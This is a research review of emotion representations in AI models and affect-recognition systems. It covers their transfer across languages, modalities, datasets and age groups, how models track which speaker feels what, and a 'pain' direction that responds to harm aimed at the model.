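Single neurons seem to transfer worse than directions do. Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, found that the neurons most selective for an emotion in speech barely overlap between languages. They also cite a study of multilingual text encoders by Singh and colleagues, in which neurons correlated with an emotion in one language often failed in others. These findings are compatible with the better results for directions, because a direction combines thousands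 of entries and can point roughly the same way in two languages even if its largest entries differ.

*Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that a search for emotion features specific to French or Spanish found none, but describes the search as underpowered. The method could use only single-token emotion words, of which there were about 6 per emotion in French and Spanish and about 18 in English. The paper also reports that Gemma often switched to English when steered on prompts in other languages. A judge that checks only for the target emotion would count such a reply as successful transfer.

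### What translation and shared labels hide

All of these comparisons assume that a label means the same thing in each language. But the Spanish word *vergüenza* covers both shame and embarrassment, which English separates, so a Spanish centroid for it would mix the two. If the English centroids for shame and embarrassment were at right angles, an even mixture would still have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, and the similarity would be higher if they were closer together. A researcher could therefore conclude from a high similarity that the two languages share an emotion, even though the Spanish word doesn't distinguish shame from embarrassment.

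Using only the labels that two datasets share can also leave out emotions. For example, suspense is one of the five classes in the Hindi stories but isn't among the nine labels in the steering experiment. A comparison limited to shared emotions will show more agreement than one that includes them all.

Translated test data leaves out some of the differences in how speakers of each language write about emotion. A story translated from English into French still describes events that an English-speaking author, or a model trained mostly on English, associates with fear. If the French version activates the same direction, the representation carries over to that situation in French, but this doesn't show whether French speakers would write about fear that way. Texts originally written in each language are better evidence of that, and their use is a strength of the eight-dataset study. The French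 dataset would also allow a test for reliance on emotion words. Étienne, Battistelli and Lecorvé (2024), in *Emotion Identification for French in Written Texts*, marked whether each emotion is named directly or only suggested, so a researcher could score a probe on the two groups separately.

Evidence about cultural differences so far comes from what models write, not from their activations. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compares models with an earlier study of people in the United States, Mexico and Chile. Both cultural groups expressed positive emotions that connect them with others, such as closeness, more strongly than ones that set them apart, such as pride. The gap was larger among the Latin American participants. The models also expressed the connecting emotions more strongly, but all except DeepSeek showed the largest gap when answering as people from the United States. For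 negative emotions, three of the six models matched the human pattern.

*Tears or Cheers?* (2026), a benchmark of situations that evoke different emotions in different cultures, found that the models' emotional tendencies varied much more in Arabic and Swahili than in other languages. The eight-dataset study included neither language. A model could represent emotions in nearly the same way in every language and still get these cases wrong, because it also has to identify which emotion a situation evokes in a given culture. For example, a single direction for pride would not be enough to determine whether a Chilean writer who has just won a prize is likely to express pride.

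## Do models that read voices, faces and body signals transfer to new settings?

When the woman who lost her job tells her mother on the phone that she is fine, her voice may reveal that she isn't. Text models don't receive her voice, but other systems work from speech, video of faces, or signals such as pulse and sweat. Researchers usually judge these systems by their predictions and rarely examine their internal representations. The results therefore show whether a system can still predict a state in a new setting, but not whether it uses the same internal pattern to do so.

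### How researchers build and test these systems

Most current speech systems start with a large network that has learned general patterns from unlabelled audio. Researchers then train a classifier on its output, using recordings labelled by emotion. Some systems also use the speaker's words. *M4SER* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) combines a speech network with a text model that reads an automatic transcript, and trains the system to find and correct transcription errors because these can mislead it about the emotion. Systems for faces often use software that estimates facial action units, which are standard codes for movements such as raising the chin. Systems for body signals often use the pulse and skin conductance, which rises with sweating.

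The simplest test trains a model on part of a dataset and tests it on the rest, and the split determines what the test measures. *AudioFM* (2026) tests on actors who were absent from the training data for two acted datasets, CREMA-D and RAVDESS. In a third, TESS, the same two actresses appear in both the training and test data and only the words are new, so a model could do well by learning how those two women sound when angry. Even a test on new actors keeps the same recording set-up, instructions and labelling method. Cross-corpus tests, which use a different dataset for testing, are the standard check because they change these too.

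Tests across datasets usually change several things at once, which makes it hard to find the cause of a drop in performance. *VoxEmo* (2026) compares four English speech datasets that differ in the source of the audio, whether the labels record the intended or the perceived emotion, and the number of emotions (four to eight). A pretrained model may also have been trained on the test data. The published training data for one of the speech models in *VoxEmo* includes two of the four datasets.

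### A new corpus or a new kind of sound

Zhang and Yao (2026), in *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back*, distinguished a change of dataset from a change in the kind of sound. They trained models to predict listeners' ratings of a sound's arousal, using three music datasets and one of environmental recordings. The ratings describe the sound, so the study does not test whether models can read a speaker's state, but its features and networks are similar to those in speech systems.

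The table shows Spearman's ρ, which measures how well the predicted ranking matches the real one (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). The first row uses features the researchers specified by hand, and the others use pretrained networks.

| Features | Same corpus | New corpus, same kind of sound | Between music and environmental sound | Loss, same kind | Loss, between kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
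| Specified by hand | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 20% | 94% |
| AST, trained on labelled general audio | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 22% | 84% |
| MERT, trained on music | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 29% | 95% |
| Wav2Vec2, trained on speech | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 31% | 90% |

Recording conditions account for some apparent successes in transfer as well as some failures. Each corpus had a typical loudness that identified it and inflated the transfer scores until Zhang and Yao set all the recordings to the same level. Cutting the music clips to six seconds, to match the environmental ones, barely changed the gap between the two kinds of transfer.

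A fifth network, CLAP, lost only 57% between music and environmental sound, but Zhang and Yao excluded it from their conclusions because its training data included the sound library used to build the environmental dataset.

### Which losses can more data or better features repair?

When a model was applied to a new corpus of the same kind, ten labelled recordings from that corpus closed 20% of the performance gap to a model trained on it, 100 closed 64%, and 200 closed 69%. Without labels, the best method closed 22% of the gap by adjusting the statistics of the features to match the new corpus. Matching them to an unrelated corpus closed 14%, so most of that improvement did not depend on matching the new corpus.

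Better features improved predictions when the original ones lacked relevant information. The original features predicted how happy film music sounded with a ρ of only 0.47, compared with 0.80 for tension. How happy music sounds depends partly on whether it is in a major or minor key, which those features don't describe. Adding 39 harmony features raised the prediction score for happiness by 0.13, and the scores for the other seven scales by 0.05 on average.

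Zhang and Yao argue that the gap between music and environmental sound is different because none of the pretrained networks closed it. They class such failures as "information-limited", meaning that the input doesn't seem to contain the necessary information. That can't be quite right here, because models trained on the environmental recordings with hand-specified features reached a ρ of at least 0.72 on that corpus. The information was available, but the rule that models had learned from music failed on these recordings.

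They called this a failure of calibration because of an editing experiment. Smoothing out changes in timbre lowered the arousal that the models predicted for both music and environmental recordings, so the direction of that effect carried over. However, a constant error in the predictions can't explain a ρ near zero, because ρ depends only on the ranking. Their feature analysis offers a better explanation. Only eight features kept the same relation to arousal in both kinds of sound, and all the features whose relation reversed measured absolute levels in the sound spectrum. Labelled environmental recordings should be able to correct those reversed relations, which more music can't do, though the figures above are for a new corpus of the same kind.

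### Acted and spontaneous emotion

Systems trained on acted speech may fail on spontaneous speech, because actors may express emotions more clearly than people do in daily life. But acted datasets also differ in how much of the emotion is in the words. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) describes two acted datasets and one spontaneous one. In eNTERFACE'05, which is acted, the scripted sentences express the intended emotion. In MELD, which uses scenes from the television series *Friends*, much of the emotion comes from delivery and context. In CMU-MOSEI, people give unscripted opinions in online videos, often in explicit terms such as "I loved it". A system that relies on words might therefore transfer better from eNTERFACE'05 to the spontaneous speech in CMU-MOSEI than to the acted speech in MELD.

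Speakers in opinion videos also have little at stake. *iMiGUE-Speech* (Kakouros, Kang and Chen, 2026) uses interviews in which the emotions arise from the results of real matches. These interviews are closer to the woman's phone call, although an interviewee may have reasons to hide disappointment.

Performance can fall sharply even between acted datasets. In *SpEmoC*, Bano, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected 30,000 clips from English-language films and television series and compared them with MELD and CAER, another television dataset. They trained four systems on each dataset and tested them on all three. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for one system, EMOE, first for fear and then for disgust.

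| Trained on | Tested on MELD | Tested on CAER | Tested on SpEmoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELD | 6 / 6 | 0 / 1 | 2 / 23 |
| CAER | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| SpEmoC | 6 / 12 | 6 / 10 | 69 / 71 |

Many of the near-zero scores occur because the system had hardly learned these emotions, not because transfer failed. MELD's training data contains 268 fearful clips and 4,710 neutral ones, so a system can do well overall by almost never answering "fear". EMOE did learn fear and disgust from SpEmoC, which is more balanced, but it lost most of that ability on the other datasets.

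The rarity of fear in the test set also lowers F1. Suppose a detector finds 60% of fearful clips and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Its F1 would be 51 on SpEmoC's test set, where 729 of 6,056 clips are fearful. The same detector would score 18 on MELD's, where only 50 of 2,610 are. EMOE's score of 6 is even lower, so rarity explains only part of the drop.

Bano and colleagues conclude that balanced training data makes recognition of rare emotions more robust. After training on SpEmoC, the four systems scored 4 to 11 for fear and 6 to 17 for disgust on the other two datasets. These scores are above zero, but one system did better on CAER for both emotions after training on MELD. The high scores for systems trained and tested on SpEmoC also call for caution, because the researchers discarded ambiguous clips and used pretrained emotion models to filter out weakly emotional ones.

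### From the laboratory to daily life

Results for body signals look much better at first. *FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) combined 19 public datasets of skin conductance and pulse, and reduced the labels to high or low arousal and positive or negative valence. It sorted the datasets into laboratory studies, constrained tasks such as mock job interviews, and recordings from daily life. Models trained on daily-life recordings reached an F1 of up to 0.79 in the laboratory and 0.78 on constrained tasks. Models trained on laboratory data reached up to 0.76 in the other two settings, and models trained on constrained tasks reached 0.88 in daily life.

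Surprisingly, models often seemed to transfer better between settings than within one. Models trained on some of the daily-life datasets and tested on another scored at most 0.49, and the same test for laboratory datasets gave about 0.5. Singh and colleagues attribute this pattern to variation within each setting. But the two kinds of score are not comparable, because the headline figures are the best results and the tests between settings used several more types of model than the two used within settings. Picking the highest of many noisy scores makes transfer look better than it typically is.

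An F1 score also depends on how common each class is. If 80% of the recordings have high arousal, a model that always predicts "high" gets an F1 of 0.89 for that class without using the signals. Some of the 19 datasets are heavily imbalanced, and six lack at least one of the four combinations of arousal and valence. The score of 0.88 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what such a model would score on the same data.

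In two of the three datasets with constrained tasks, participants also did physical exercise, including running. A racing pulse is a good sign of high arousal in those two datasets, but a model that learned to detect exertion could confuse someone running for a bus with someone who has just lost their job.

People also differ in how their bodies react. Singh and colleagues rescaled each participant's features to that person's own range, which a product could do only after collecting some data from a new user. Learning how an individual responds takes much more data. Zhang and Yao estimated how much is needed from one listener before a model fitted to that person works better than the average relation across listeners. The median was 67 ratings per person for urban soundscapes and 166 for music. For skin conductance during music, it was 318 observations, but most of those estimates were indistinguishable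 from noise.

### Depression in a German trial and English interviews

Depression lasts longer than an emotion, so signs of it might be less tied to a particular moment. Sadeghi, Richer and colleagues (2026) tested this with two datasets in *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?* One came from a German trial in which 256 participants, half of whom had a depressive disorder, watched words and videos of themselves on a phone and then practised exercises for regulating emotion. The other contained 275 English-language interviews with a virtual interviewer. The models used facial action units, head position and gaze.

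Predictions of severity transferred badly. Models trained on 80% of the trial participants reached a concordance correlation of 0.21 with interviewees' questionnaire scores in the best of seven configurations, and no more than 0.08 in the others. Models trained on all the participants reached at most 0.15. But even a model trained on other interviews scored only 0.08, so transfer could not have lowered performance much.

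Classifying interviewees as depressed or not depressed worked better. Models trained on 80% of the trial participants reached an AUROC of up to 0.65, and those trained on all participants reached up to 0.70, compared with 0.58 for a model trained on interviews. The test set contained only 56 people, 17 of whom counted as depressed. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.49 to 0.81 around the 0.65, without accounting for the selection of the best configuration, so the result is compatible with weak transfer or none.

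The severity and diagnosis results also differ partly because they use different measures. If a model overestimates everyone's depression by the same amount, the concordance correlation falls but the AUROC doesn't change. In the opposite direction, from interviews to the trial, one configuration had an AUROC of 1.00 but an F1 of 0.33. It ranked the participants perfectly but classified them poorly because its cut-off was badly placed. That test had at most 13 people, so the perfect ranking may be luck.

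Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that transfer depends mainly on how similar the situations are, and that passive watching transfers best because deliberate expressions can mask signs of depression. Their results only partly support this. The AUROC of 0.70 came from the passive phase, but the 0.65 and the best severity score came from an exercise in which participants argued aloud against negative thoughts.

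### Appraisals and labels across age groups

A model might transfer better if it predicted how someone evaluates a situation instead of which emotion they feel. Fournier, Azzakhnini and colleagues (2026), in *Appraisal Dimensions Generalise Better than Emotion Labels for Cross-Age Affect Recognition*, compared the two approaches in French speakers doing memory and attention exercises with a virtual assistant controlled by a hidden person. They recorded 52 young adults and used an earlier dataset of older adults, some with mild cognitive impairment.

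Annotators rated 23 emotion labels, and the researchers kept five for the comparison: relaxed, interested, frustrated, annoyed and surprised. The annotators also rated five qualities that the researchers call appraisal dimensions: novelty, pleasantness, whether events helped or hindered the participant's goals, ability to cope, and arousal. The researchers trained models on speech, transcripts and video from one age group and tested them on the other.

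The reported Bayes factors compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. One is that performance was negligible (within a narrow band around zero), and the other is that it was above that band.

| Training and test groups | Emotion labels | Appraisals |
|---|---|---|
| Older adults, then young adults | 19 to 1 for negligible | 57 to 1 for better |
| Young adults, then older adults | 2 to 1 for better, which is inconclusive | 14 to 1 for better |

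These figures support the claim that appraisals remained predictable in a new age group while labels mostly did not, but they don't show that accuracy fell less for appraisals. When Fournier and colleagues tested whether the effect of the training data differed between labels and appraisals, the evidence favoured no difference by more than 1,000 to 1. Appraisals were already easier to predict within a single age group. In young adults, the average concordance correlation was 0.37 for appraisals and 0.25 for labels, so appraisals could lose a similar amount and still be above the threshold.

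Appraisal theory gives one reason why people's judgements of their situation might be easier to predict than emotion labels. Suppose a young and an older participant both fail an exercise and think it is too hard for them. One looks annoyed and the other surprised, but both judge that things are not going as they want. If signs of that judgement are similar at both ages, a model can detect it even when the emotion labels differ.

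Another, less theoretical reason is that annotators agreed more about appraisals (correlations of 0.28 to 0.49 for individual clips) than about the intensity of the five emotions (0.11 to 0.38), which gave models more consistent targets to learn from. The appraisals include pleasantness and arousal, so rating scales in general may work better than emotion categories. A comparison with a model that predicts only valence and arousal would help separate these explanations.

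### Can a face show what someone feels?

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) argue in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* that facial movements do not map reliably onto emotions. Angry people often don't scowl, and people scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. Facial expressions of anger also vary with the situation and the culture. On this view, software can detect a scowl, but it can't label someone angry from the scowl alone.

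In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 100 are angry. If 30% of the angry people and 10% of the others are scowling, then 30 of the scowling people are angry and 90 are not. Only a quarter of the people scowling are angry, even though angry people are three times as likely to scowl.

The best reply is that expressions still carry information even though there is no fixed code. Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, used a neural network to analyse expressions in six million videos from 144 countries. Certain expressions tended to occur in certain contexts, such as weddings or sports, and 70% of this pattern was common to 12 regions of the world. This is good evidence against the idea that facial movements vary arbitrarily between cultures. But the study relates expressions to situations, not to what people felt, and a wedding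 guest may smile out of politeness.

Appraisal theorists reply differently. Fournier and colleagues describe a model by Scherer and others in which observers use cues from the face, voice and body to reconstruct how a person has appraised a situation. A lowered brow might then indicate an obstacle, whether the person is angry or only concentrating. Fournier and colleagues' own results give this little support for faces alone. In young adults, facial action units predicted labels with an average concordance of 0.03 and appraisals with 0.02. A general image network that also took in context did better, at 0.13 and 0.18, but transcripts predicted better than either. These scores measure agreement with annotators, so even a high score would not answer Barrett and Adolphs's question about felt emotion.

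### When the label measures something else

Training on one kind of label and testing on another can make a system look as if it has failed to transfer. This happened with the speech model that lost nearly all its agreement on arousal when speakers' own ratings replaced observers' ratings of the same monologues. Datasets that use the same kind of annotator may still combine the votes differently. If three of five listeners hear sadness and two hear anger, a majority rule labels the clip "sad", while a rule that keeps every emotion with more than a quarter of the votes labels it both "sad" and "angry". *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) tests how such rules affect transfer from podcasts to another speech dataset.

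In *FEEL*, models trained on labels that came from the task or video reached at most 0.63 on self-reports, but 0.87 on expert annotations. The expert annotations all come from one dataset of 38 people in mock job interviews. That dataset may just be easy, since models trained on it reached an F1 of 0.99 for arousal, so the difference may have little to do with the labels.

The mismatch is larger when a body signal replaces a rating. Zhang and Yao tried to predict how often listeners' skin conductance responded to a song. The best predictor was the listeners' own valence ratings, which reached a ρ of 0.12, though the measurements were reliable enough to allow 0.38. The sounds' acoustic features did no better. More labelled body data might help, but Zhang and Yao couldn't test that. Even a model that perfectly predicted what people say about music might predict little about how their bodies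 respond to it.

### One valence axis for text, images, sound and brain activity?

Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, makes the boldest claim about transfer, that a single valence axis connects text, images, sound and brain recordings. He finds the axis in each network from the averages for nine emotions, much as he and his colleagues did when they compared languages, and scores each input by its position on that axis.

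He trained a classifier on labelled text to predict positive or negative sentiment from this score. It has two parameters, enough for a slope and a cut-off. Without further training on labels, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96 on images, 0.76 on audio and 0.83 on brain recordings. A more general method that looked for 16 shared dimensions scored 0.53, close to chance.

These numbers are evidence that separately trained networks each have a direction that tracks valence, but weaker evidence that the networks share a representation of it. An image network and a language model have different activation spaces, so the method finds a new axis in each, and only the rule for interpreting a score transfers. If finding the image axis requires images sorted by emotion, the sorting provides much of the information that sentiment labels would.

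The claim comes from one preprint by a single author, and it contrasts with his group's poor results across languages. If the axis represented valence in general, it would be expected to work for French as well as for photographs. A stricter test would pair each image with a description of the same scene and check whether the two scores agree, both within the pleasant scenes and within the unpleasant ones.

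## Do models keep track of whose state it is, and does that hold across relationships?

Suppose the woman who lost her job writes to a chatbot, "My brother is at the door, shouting about the money I owe him. I don't dare open it." She is frightened, her brother is angry, and the chatbot's reply will probably be calm. Probes for fear and anger could both give high scores on this message without showing which person is frightened.

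A model needs some way to connect each emotion to a person. If it only added a fear direction and an anger direction to one activation, a message from an angry woman about her frightened brother would produce the same sum as a message from a frightened woman about her angry brother. The model could avoid this by using separate directions for different people, by encoding their emotions at different places in the text, or by looking up a person's emotion when it becomes relevant. There is some evidence for each of these in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

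### The present speaker and the other speaker

Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, with a randomly chosen emotion for each. An excited human might talk to a melancholy assistant, for example. Because the two emotions varied independently, averaging over all the dialogues with a frightened human largely cancels out the assistant's emotions. For each emotion, the researchers computed four vectors, one for each combination of whose emotion it was and whose turn the activations came from:

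| | Activations from the human's turns | Activations from the assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two present-speaker vectors for an emotion were very similar, and so were the two other-speaker vectors, but the two kinds were nearly at right angles to each other. So Claude seems to have one direction for the current speaker's fear and another for the other speaker's fear, rather than one for the human's and one for the assistant's.

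Suppose the woman is talking to her brother on the phone. If p stands for a present-speaker vector and o for an other-speaker vector, the activation during her turn would be roughly

h = a·p_fear + b·o_anger + everything else

where a and b are the strengths of the two emotions. If she were angry and he were frightened, the sum would contain p_anger and o_fear instead, so the model could tell the two situations apart. A probe along p_fear would detect her fear but almost none of his.

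The other-speaker vectors are also arranged much like the present-speaker vectors, with similar emotions close together in both sets, but a probe from one set would fail on the other.

To test whether these directions are specific to the chatbot setting, the researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" in the dialogues with "Person 1" and "Person 2" and recomputed the vectors. The new vectors were very similar to the old ones, both for plain transcripts and for transcripts framed as a story told by the assistant. The model apparently uses the same directions for any two speakers.

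Models do represent the roles of user and assistant in other ways. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, had a model write reflections on 720 real chats, once from the user's perspective and once from the assistant's. The difference between the average activations for the two sets gave a direction for the user's role, and adding it to Qwen 3.5 9B's activations made the model's messages shorter and more informal. A model could in principle combine such a direction with its representation of the current speaker's fear to represent that the *user* is afraid, but neither study tests for this.

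Sofroniew and colleagues think the other-speaker vectors partly encode how the present speaker might react to the other's emotion. So during a chatbot's reply, the other-speaker vector for fear may reflect both the woman's fear and the reassurance the chatbot is about to give her. The two-speaker experiment also doesn't cover the brother in her original message, because he isn't a speaker.

### Just before the reply

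The emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues built from stories are more similar to the present-speaker vectors than to the other-speaker vectors, so what they measure should change when the turn passes from the user to the assistant.

The researchers tested this with eight prompts in which the user's emotion differs from the one a good reply would express. In one, the user has had sharp chest pains for weeks but is sure it's nothing to worry about. In another, the user's boss has fired them after fifteen years without explanation. The researchers compared the vectors' activations at the end of the user's message with those at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The correlation was only 0.11. The "loving" vector rose at the colon for every prompt, including one in which the user complains about a useless answer.

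The activations at the colon correlated at 0.87 with the average activations over the first 20 tokens of the reply, compared with 0.59 for those at the end of the user's message. If all three correlations came from the same data points, the correlation between the colon and end-of-message activations would have to be at least about 0.1, so 0.11 would be close to the lowest possible value. The calculations may have used different sets of vectors.

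The 0.11 also isn't a general measure of how independent the two positions are, because the researchers chose prompts where the emotions ought to differ. When an excited user gets an enthusiastic reply, the "happy" vector is active for both. In one such chat, though, the "calm" vector was inactive on the user's message, which was full of exclamation marks, and active on the assistant's measured reply. The "loving" and "proud" vectors were also active mainly during the reply.

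A distress alarm that applied these vectors to activations just before the reply would mostly measure the tone of the reply, so a chatbot's kind answer to the frightened woman could make her seem calm. Activations from her message would be a better guide to her state, but the vectors can still reflect the danger in a situation rather than the writer's feelings, as they did when a cheerful user had taken an overdose of Tylenol.

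### When the text mentions someone again

The only evidence of the brother's anger is what the woman writes about him. Sofroniew and colleagues studied people described in this way using 16 short texts. Each text says that two people feel different emotions, then mentions both people again. An example would be "Anna is calm but Ben is furious. I have to sit next to her and across from him."

At "her", activation of the vector for Anna's emotion is low in the early layers and rises in the later ones, while activation of the vector for Ben's stays low. The model evidently retrieves the right emotion when the text returns to a person. This fits the mechanism that *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) calls a "lookback", which links beliefs to characters and retrieves them later.

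These texts are easier than the woman's message because they name each emotion. A model could handle them by copying the word "furious" to the next mention of Ben, whereas it would first have to infer the brother's anger from his shouting. If the texts always mentioned the two people again in their original order, a model could also get the right answer by matching that order, without tracking who felt what.

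### The search for a lasting state

In all of these tests, the vectors follow whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text. But the woman is still frightened even if she only asks when the nearest locksmith opens. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe to find a lasting state, which was meant to identify a speaker's emotion at *every* token, whether or not it was relevant there.

They generated five kinds of dialogue, each with a preamble that described a character's emotional state. They trained the probe on activations from that character's turns in all five kinds, and held out a tenth of the data for testing. The probe classified the emotion as one of 15.

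| What the character does | Probe accuracy (chance is 0.067) |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 0.713 |
| Hides the emotion | 0.760 |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 0.386 |
| Writes a story | 0.760 |
| Talks about other people | 0.826 |

These results are weak evidence for a lasting state, because the probe had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues. It does well on those dialogues even when the character conceals the emotion, but on ordinary documents its scores were very low overall and it picked out passages with little emotional content.

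The held-out dialogues couldn't reveal such quirks because they came from the same prompts as the training data. If the model that wrote the dialogues gave sad characters shorter sentences, for instance, the probe could use sentence length in both sets. Training on four kinds of dialogue and testing on the fifth would have made it harder for the probe to rely on these quirks. The low score on neutral topics is also suspicious, because a state present at every token should be about as easy to read when the character discusses the weather as when the character writes a story, unless the story contains clues to the emotion.

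The failure doesn't rule out a lasting state. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the model may represent it non-linearly or store it in its keys and values. For each token, attention keeps a key, which later tokens use to find that token, and a value, which is the information they get from it. The model could then store the woman's fear at the words "I don't dare open it" and retrieve it if she later asked how to calm down, even if the fear was absent from the activations while she asked about the locksmith.

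The same search turned up a representation of "deflected" emotion, as when a character stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally make them angry. This might be useful for messages like "I'm fine, don't worry". But it represents someone holding back an emotion in a particular situation, which is different from keeping track of how they feel over time.

### A trace hundreds of tokens later

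*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (Zhang and Zhong, 2025) reports a seemingly opposite result. In Qwen3-4B and LLaMA 3.2-3B, the emotion of a user's message remained detectable hundreds of tokens into the model's reply.

Their dataset contained about 400,000 short texts in the style of Reddit comments, some of them real and some written or rewritten by a language model. Each had a label for one of six emotions or "neutral". The researchers gave the models messages from this dataset, let them write replies of up to 512 tokens, and trained a probe to recover the label of the user's message from the activation at a single token of the reply. The probe was a small neural network that also received the token's position, k:

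predicted emotion = f(h_k, k)

Anger and fear remained detectable longest. Joy, surprise and disgust faded quickly, though the probes often confused disgust with anger in the messages themselves.

A lasting state could explain this, but so could repeated lookups, because the user's message stays in the model's context throughout the reply. The probe might also be detecting the style of the reply, since replies to angry people differ from replies to happy people even when they don't sound angry. Qwen3-32B labelled only 18% of Qwen3-4B's replies to angry messages as angry, but 81% of its replies to joyful messages as joyful. Yet anger lasted longer than joy. Zhang and Zhong suggest that the models keep up a calming or explanatory tone with angry users, but acknowledge a user's joy briefly and move on.

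Running each reply through the model again without the user's message could separate these explanations. If the probe still recovered the emotion, the text of the reply would be enough to explain the result. If the probe failed, the model must have been drawing on the message, either through lookups or a lasting state.

The two studies don't really conflict, because they used different data and looked for different things. Sofroniew and colleagues' probe could also recover emotions from dialogues that resembled its training data, but it failed on ordinary documents. Zhang and Zhong tested persistence only on messages from their own dataset. Their probe also had access to each token's position, so it could learn one rule for token 10 and another for token 300. Its success shows that some trace of the message remains, but not that one direction represents the user's emotion throughout.

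A trace of an old message can also be misleading about the person's current state. If the woman wrote ten minutes later that her brother had gone and she felt silly for panicking, a probe that still detected fear would match her first message but not how she now felt. Zhang and Zhong used single messages with single replies, so their experiment can't show how the trace changes when a user's feelings do. Their labels came from Qwen3-32B, and at least one is hard to defend. The paper gives "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!" as an example of a sad message.

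Human emotions last longer than a vector that switches off at the next sentence, but they change over time, unlike a trace that never updates. *SCoPE* (2026) summarises psychological research on "emotional inertia", the tendency of earlier emotions to carry over into later ones. Emotions also fade towards a baseline, at rates that depend on the person and the situation. According to *SCoPE*, most systems that recognise emotions in conversations do not model these changes explicitly and instead rely on the network's general handling of sequences.

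Developers can also track the user's state outside the language model. *Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking* (2026) uses a statistical model to divide a conversation into stretches with a stable emotional state, based on valence and arousal in the speech and text. Adding summaries of these stretches to a language model's prompt improved its answers in a clinical question-answering test when the user's emotions fluctuated, but made no significant difference when they were steady. The summaries may have helped because the language model was bad at following changes on its own, or because they drew on the user's voice, which isn't in the transcript.

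### Harm to the model and suffering in the user

A model that distinguishes between speakers should respond differently to an insult aimed at it and to a user's account of being insulted. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, tested this with a direction for pain in 25 open-weight models of 2 to 72 billion parameters. The preprint came out in September 2026, and its third version, from the end of October, added the tests of whose harm the direction responds to.

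The researchers use "pain" broadly, to include grief, humiliation, acting against one's values and repeated failure as well as physical pain. They wrote 200 sentences, half about pain and half as controls about things that could be confused with it, such as fear, bad news and harmless bodily sensations. They calculated the pain direction as the difference between the average for the pain sentences and the average for the controls, with variation that was common in the controls removed. They wrote one set of sentences to a fixed template and another in freer language, and averaged the results from the two.

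They then had the models process 420 short conversations. In 220, the user mistreats the model, for instance by insulting it or repeatedly rejecting its work. In another 100, the user is suffering, and the remaining 100 are neutral. They recorded the activation just before the reply. The table shows average scores in standard deviations from each model's mean over all the conversations.

| Direction | Harm to the model | User's suffering | Neutral |
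|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | +0.43 | −0.60 | −0.35 |
| Fear | +0.16 | +0.38 | −0.74 |
| Negative emotion | +0.23 | +0.29 | −0.79 |
| Sadness | +0.01 | +0.30 | −0.32 |

The pain direction scored higher for harm to the model than for the user's suffering in all 25 models. Tagliabue and colleagues describe the opposite pattern for fear and negative emotion. On average, those two directions did score higher for the user's suffering, but only slightly, and both scored well above the neutral level in either case.

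Users in physical pain had the lowest pain score of all 21 types of conversation, at −1.43. A probe that used this direction just before the reply would therefore rank someone with a kidney stone below someone making small talk. In simple sentences, the direction still separated third-person descriptions of pain from controls, with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. But in the freer sentences, the average score fell from +0.84 for "I" to −0.07 for "she", "he" or "they", so a cut-off chosen for first-person text would miss much of the pain described in the third person.

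### Does the pain direction follow the model or the next speaker?

The direction might simply respond to hostility, because the conversations about harm to the model are mostly hostile, while those about the user's suffering involve grief, crises or illness. To test this, the researchers rewrote 60 of the hostile conversations so that users direct the same words at themselves, turning "You're an idiot" into "I'm an idiot".

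| Conversations | Pain score, aimed at the model | Pain score, aimed at the user |
|---|---|---|
| Anger and insults | +0.58 | +0.12 |
| Denying personhood | +0.70 | +0.19 |
| Rude criticism | +0.25 | −0.15 |

The scores lose about half of their rise above the neutral conversations, which scored −0.36. The target therefore matters a good deal, but the other half remains when nobody is attacking the model. Part of the loss could also be because users who berate themselves seem to be suffering, which itself lowers the pain score.

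Individual words don't explain the gap between harm to the model and the user's suffering. The researchers built the same kind of direction from four sets of word embeddings, which represent words without their context. With these embeddings, the gap ranged from −0.44 to +0.30, compared with +1.03 for the language models.

The most informative test swapped the roles, so that the assistant said all the user's original lines. The researchers then took the activation just before the *user's* reply. The gap hardly changed, from +1.07 to +0.98 for the same conversations. On the raw scores it shrank more, to a median of 0.77 of its original size. So the direction also responds when the user is the target of insults, provided the user speaks next.

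Which character was about to reply made little difference either. When the researchers removed the chatbot format and had "Speaker 2" introduce itself as one of nine characters, including Marie Curie and a talking teapot, the average score for harm stayed between +0.57 and +0.60. But the gap on the raw scores shrank to a median of 0.22 of its original size when they presented each conversation as lines between two characters in a book the user was writing. In that version, the model was neither the target nor about to speak as one of the characters.

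According to the preprint's abstract, the pain direction responds to harm targeting the model and not to suffering in the user. This describes ordinary chats, where the model always speaks next. The later tests suggest that the direction depends on the position of the next speaker, much like the present-speaker vectors in Claude. Tagliabue and colleagues do not draw this conclusion because they can't tell whether the model really took on the characters, or use activations from just before the reply to distinguish the model's own state from the next speaker's.

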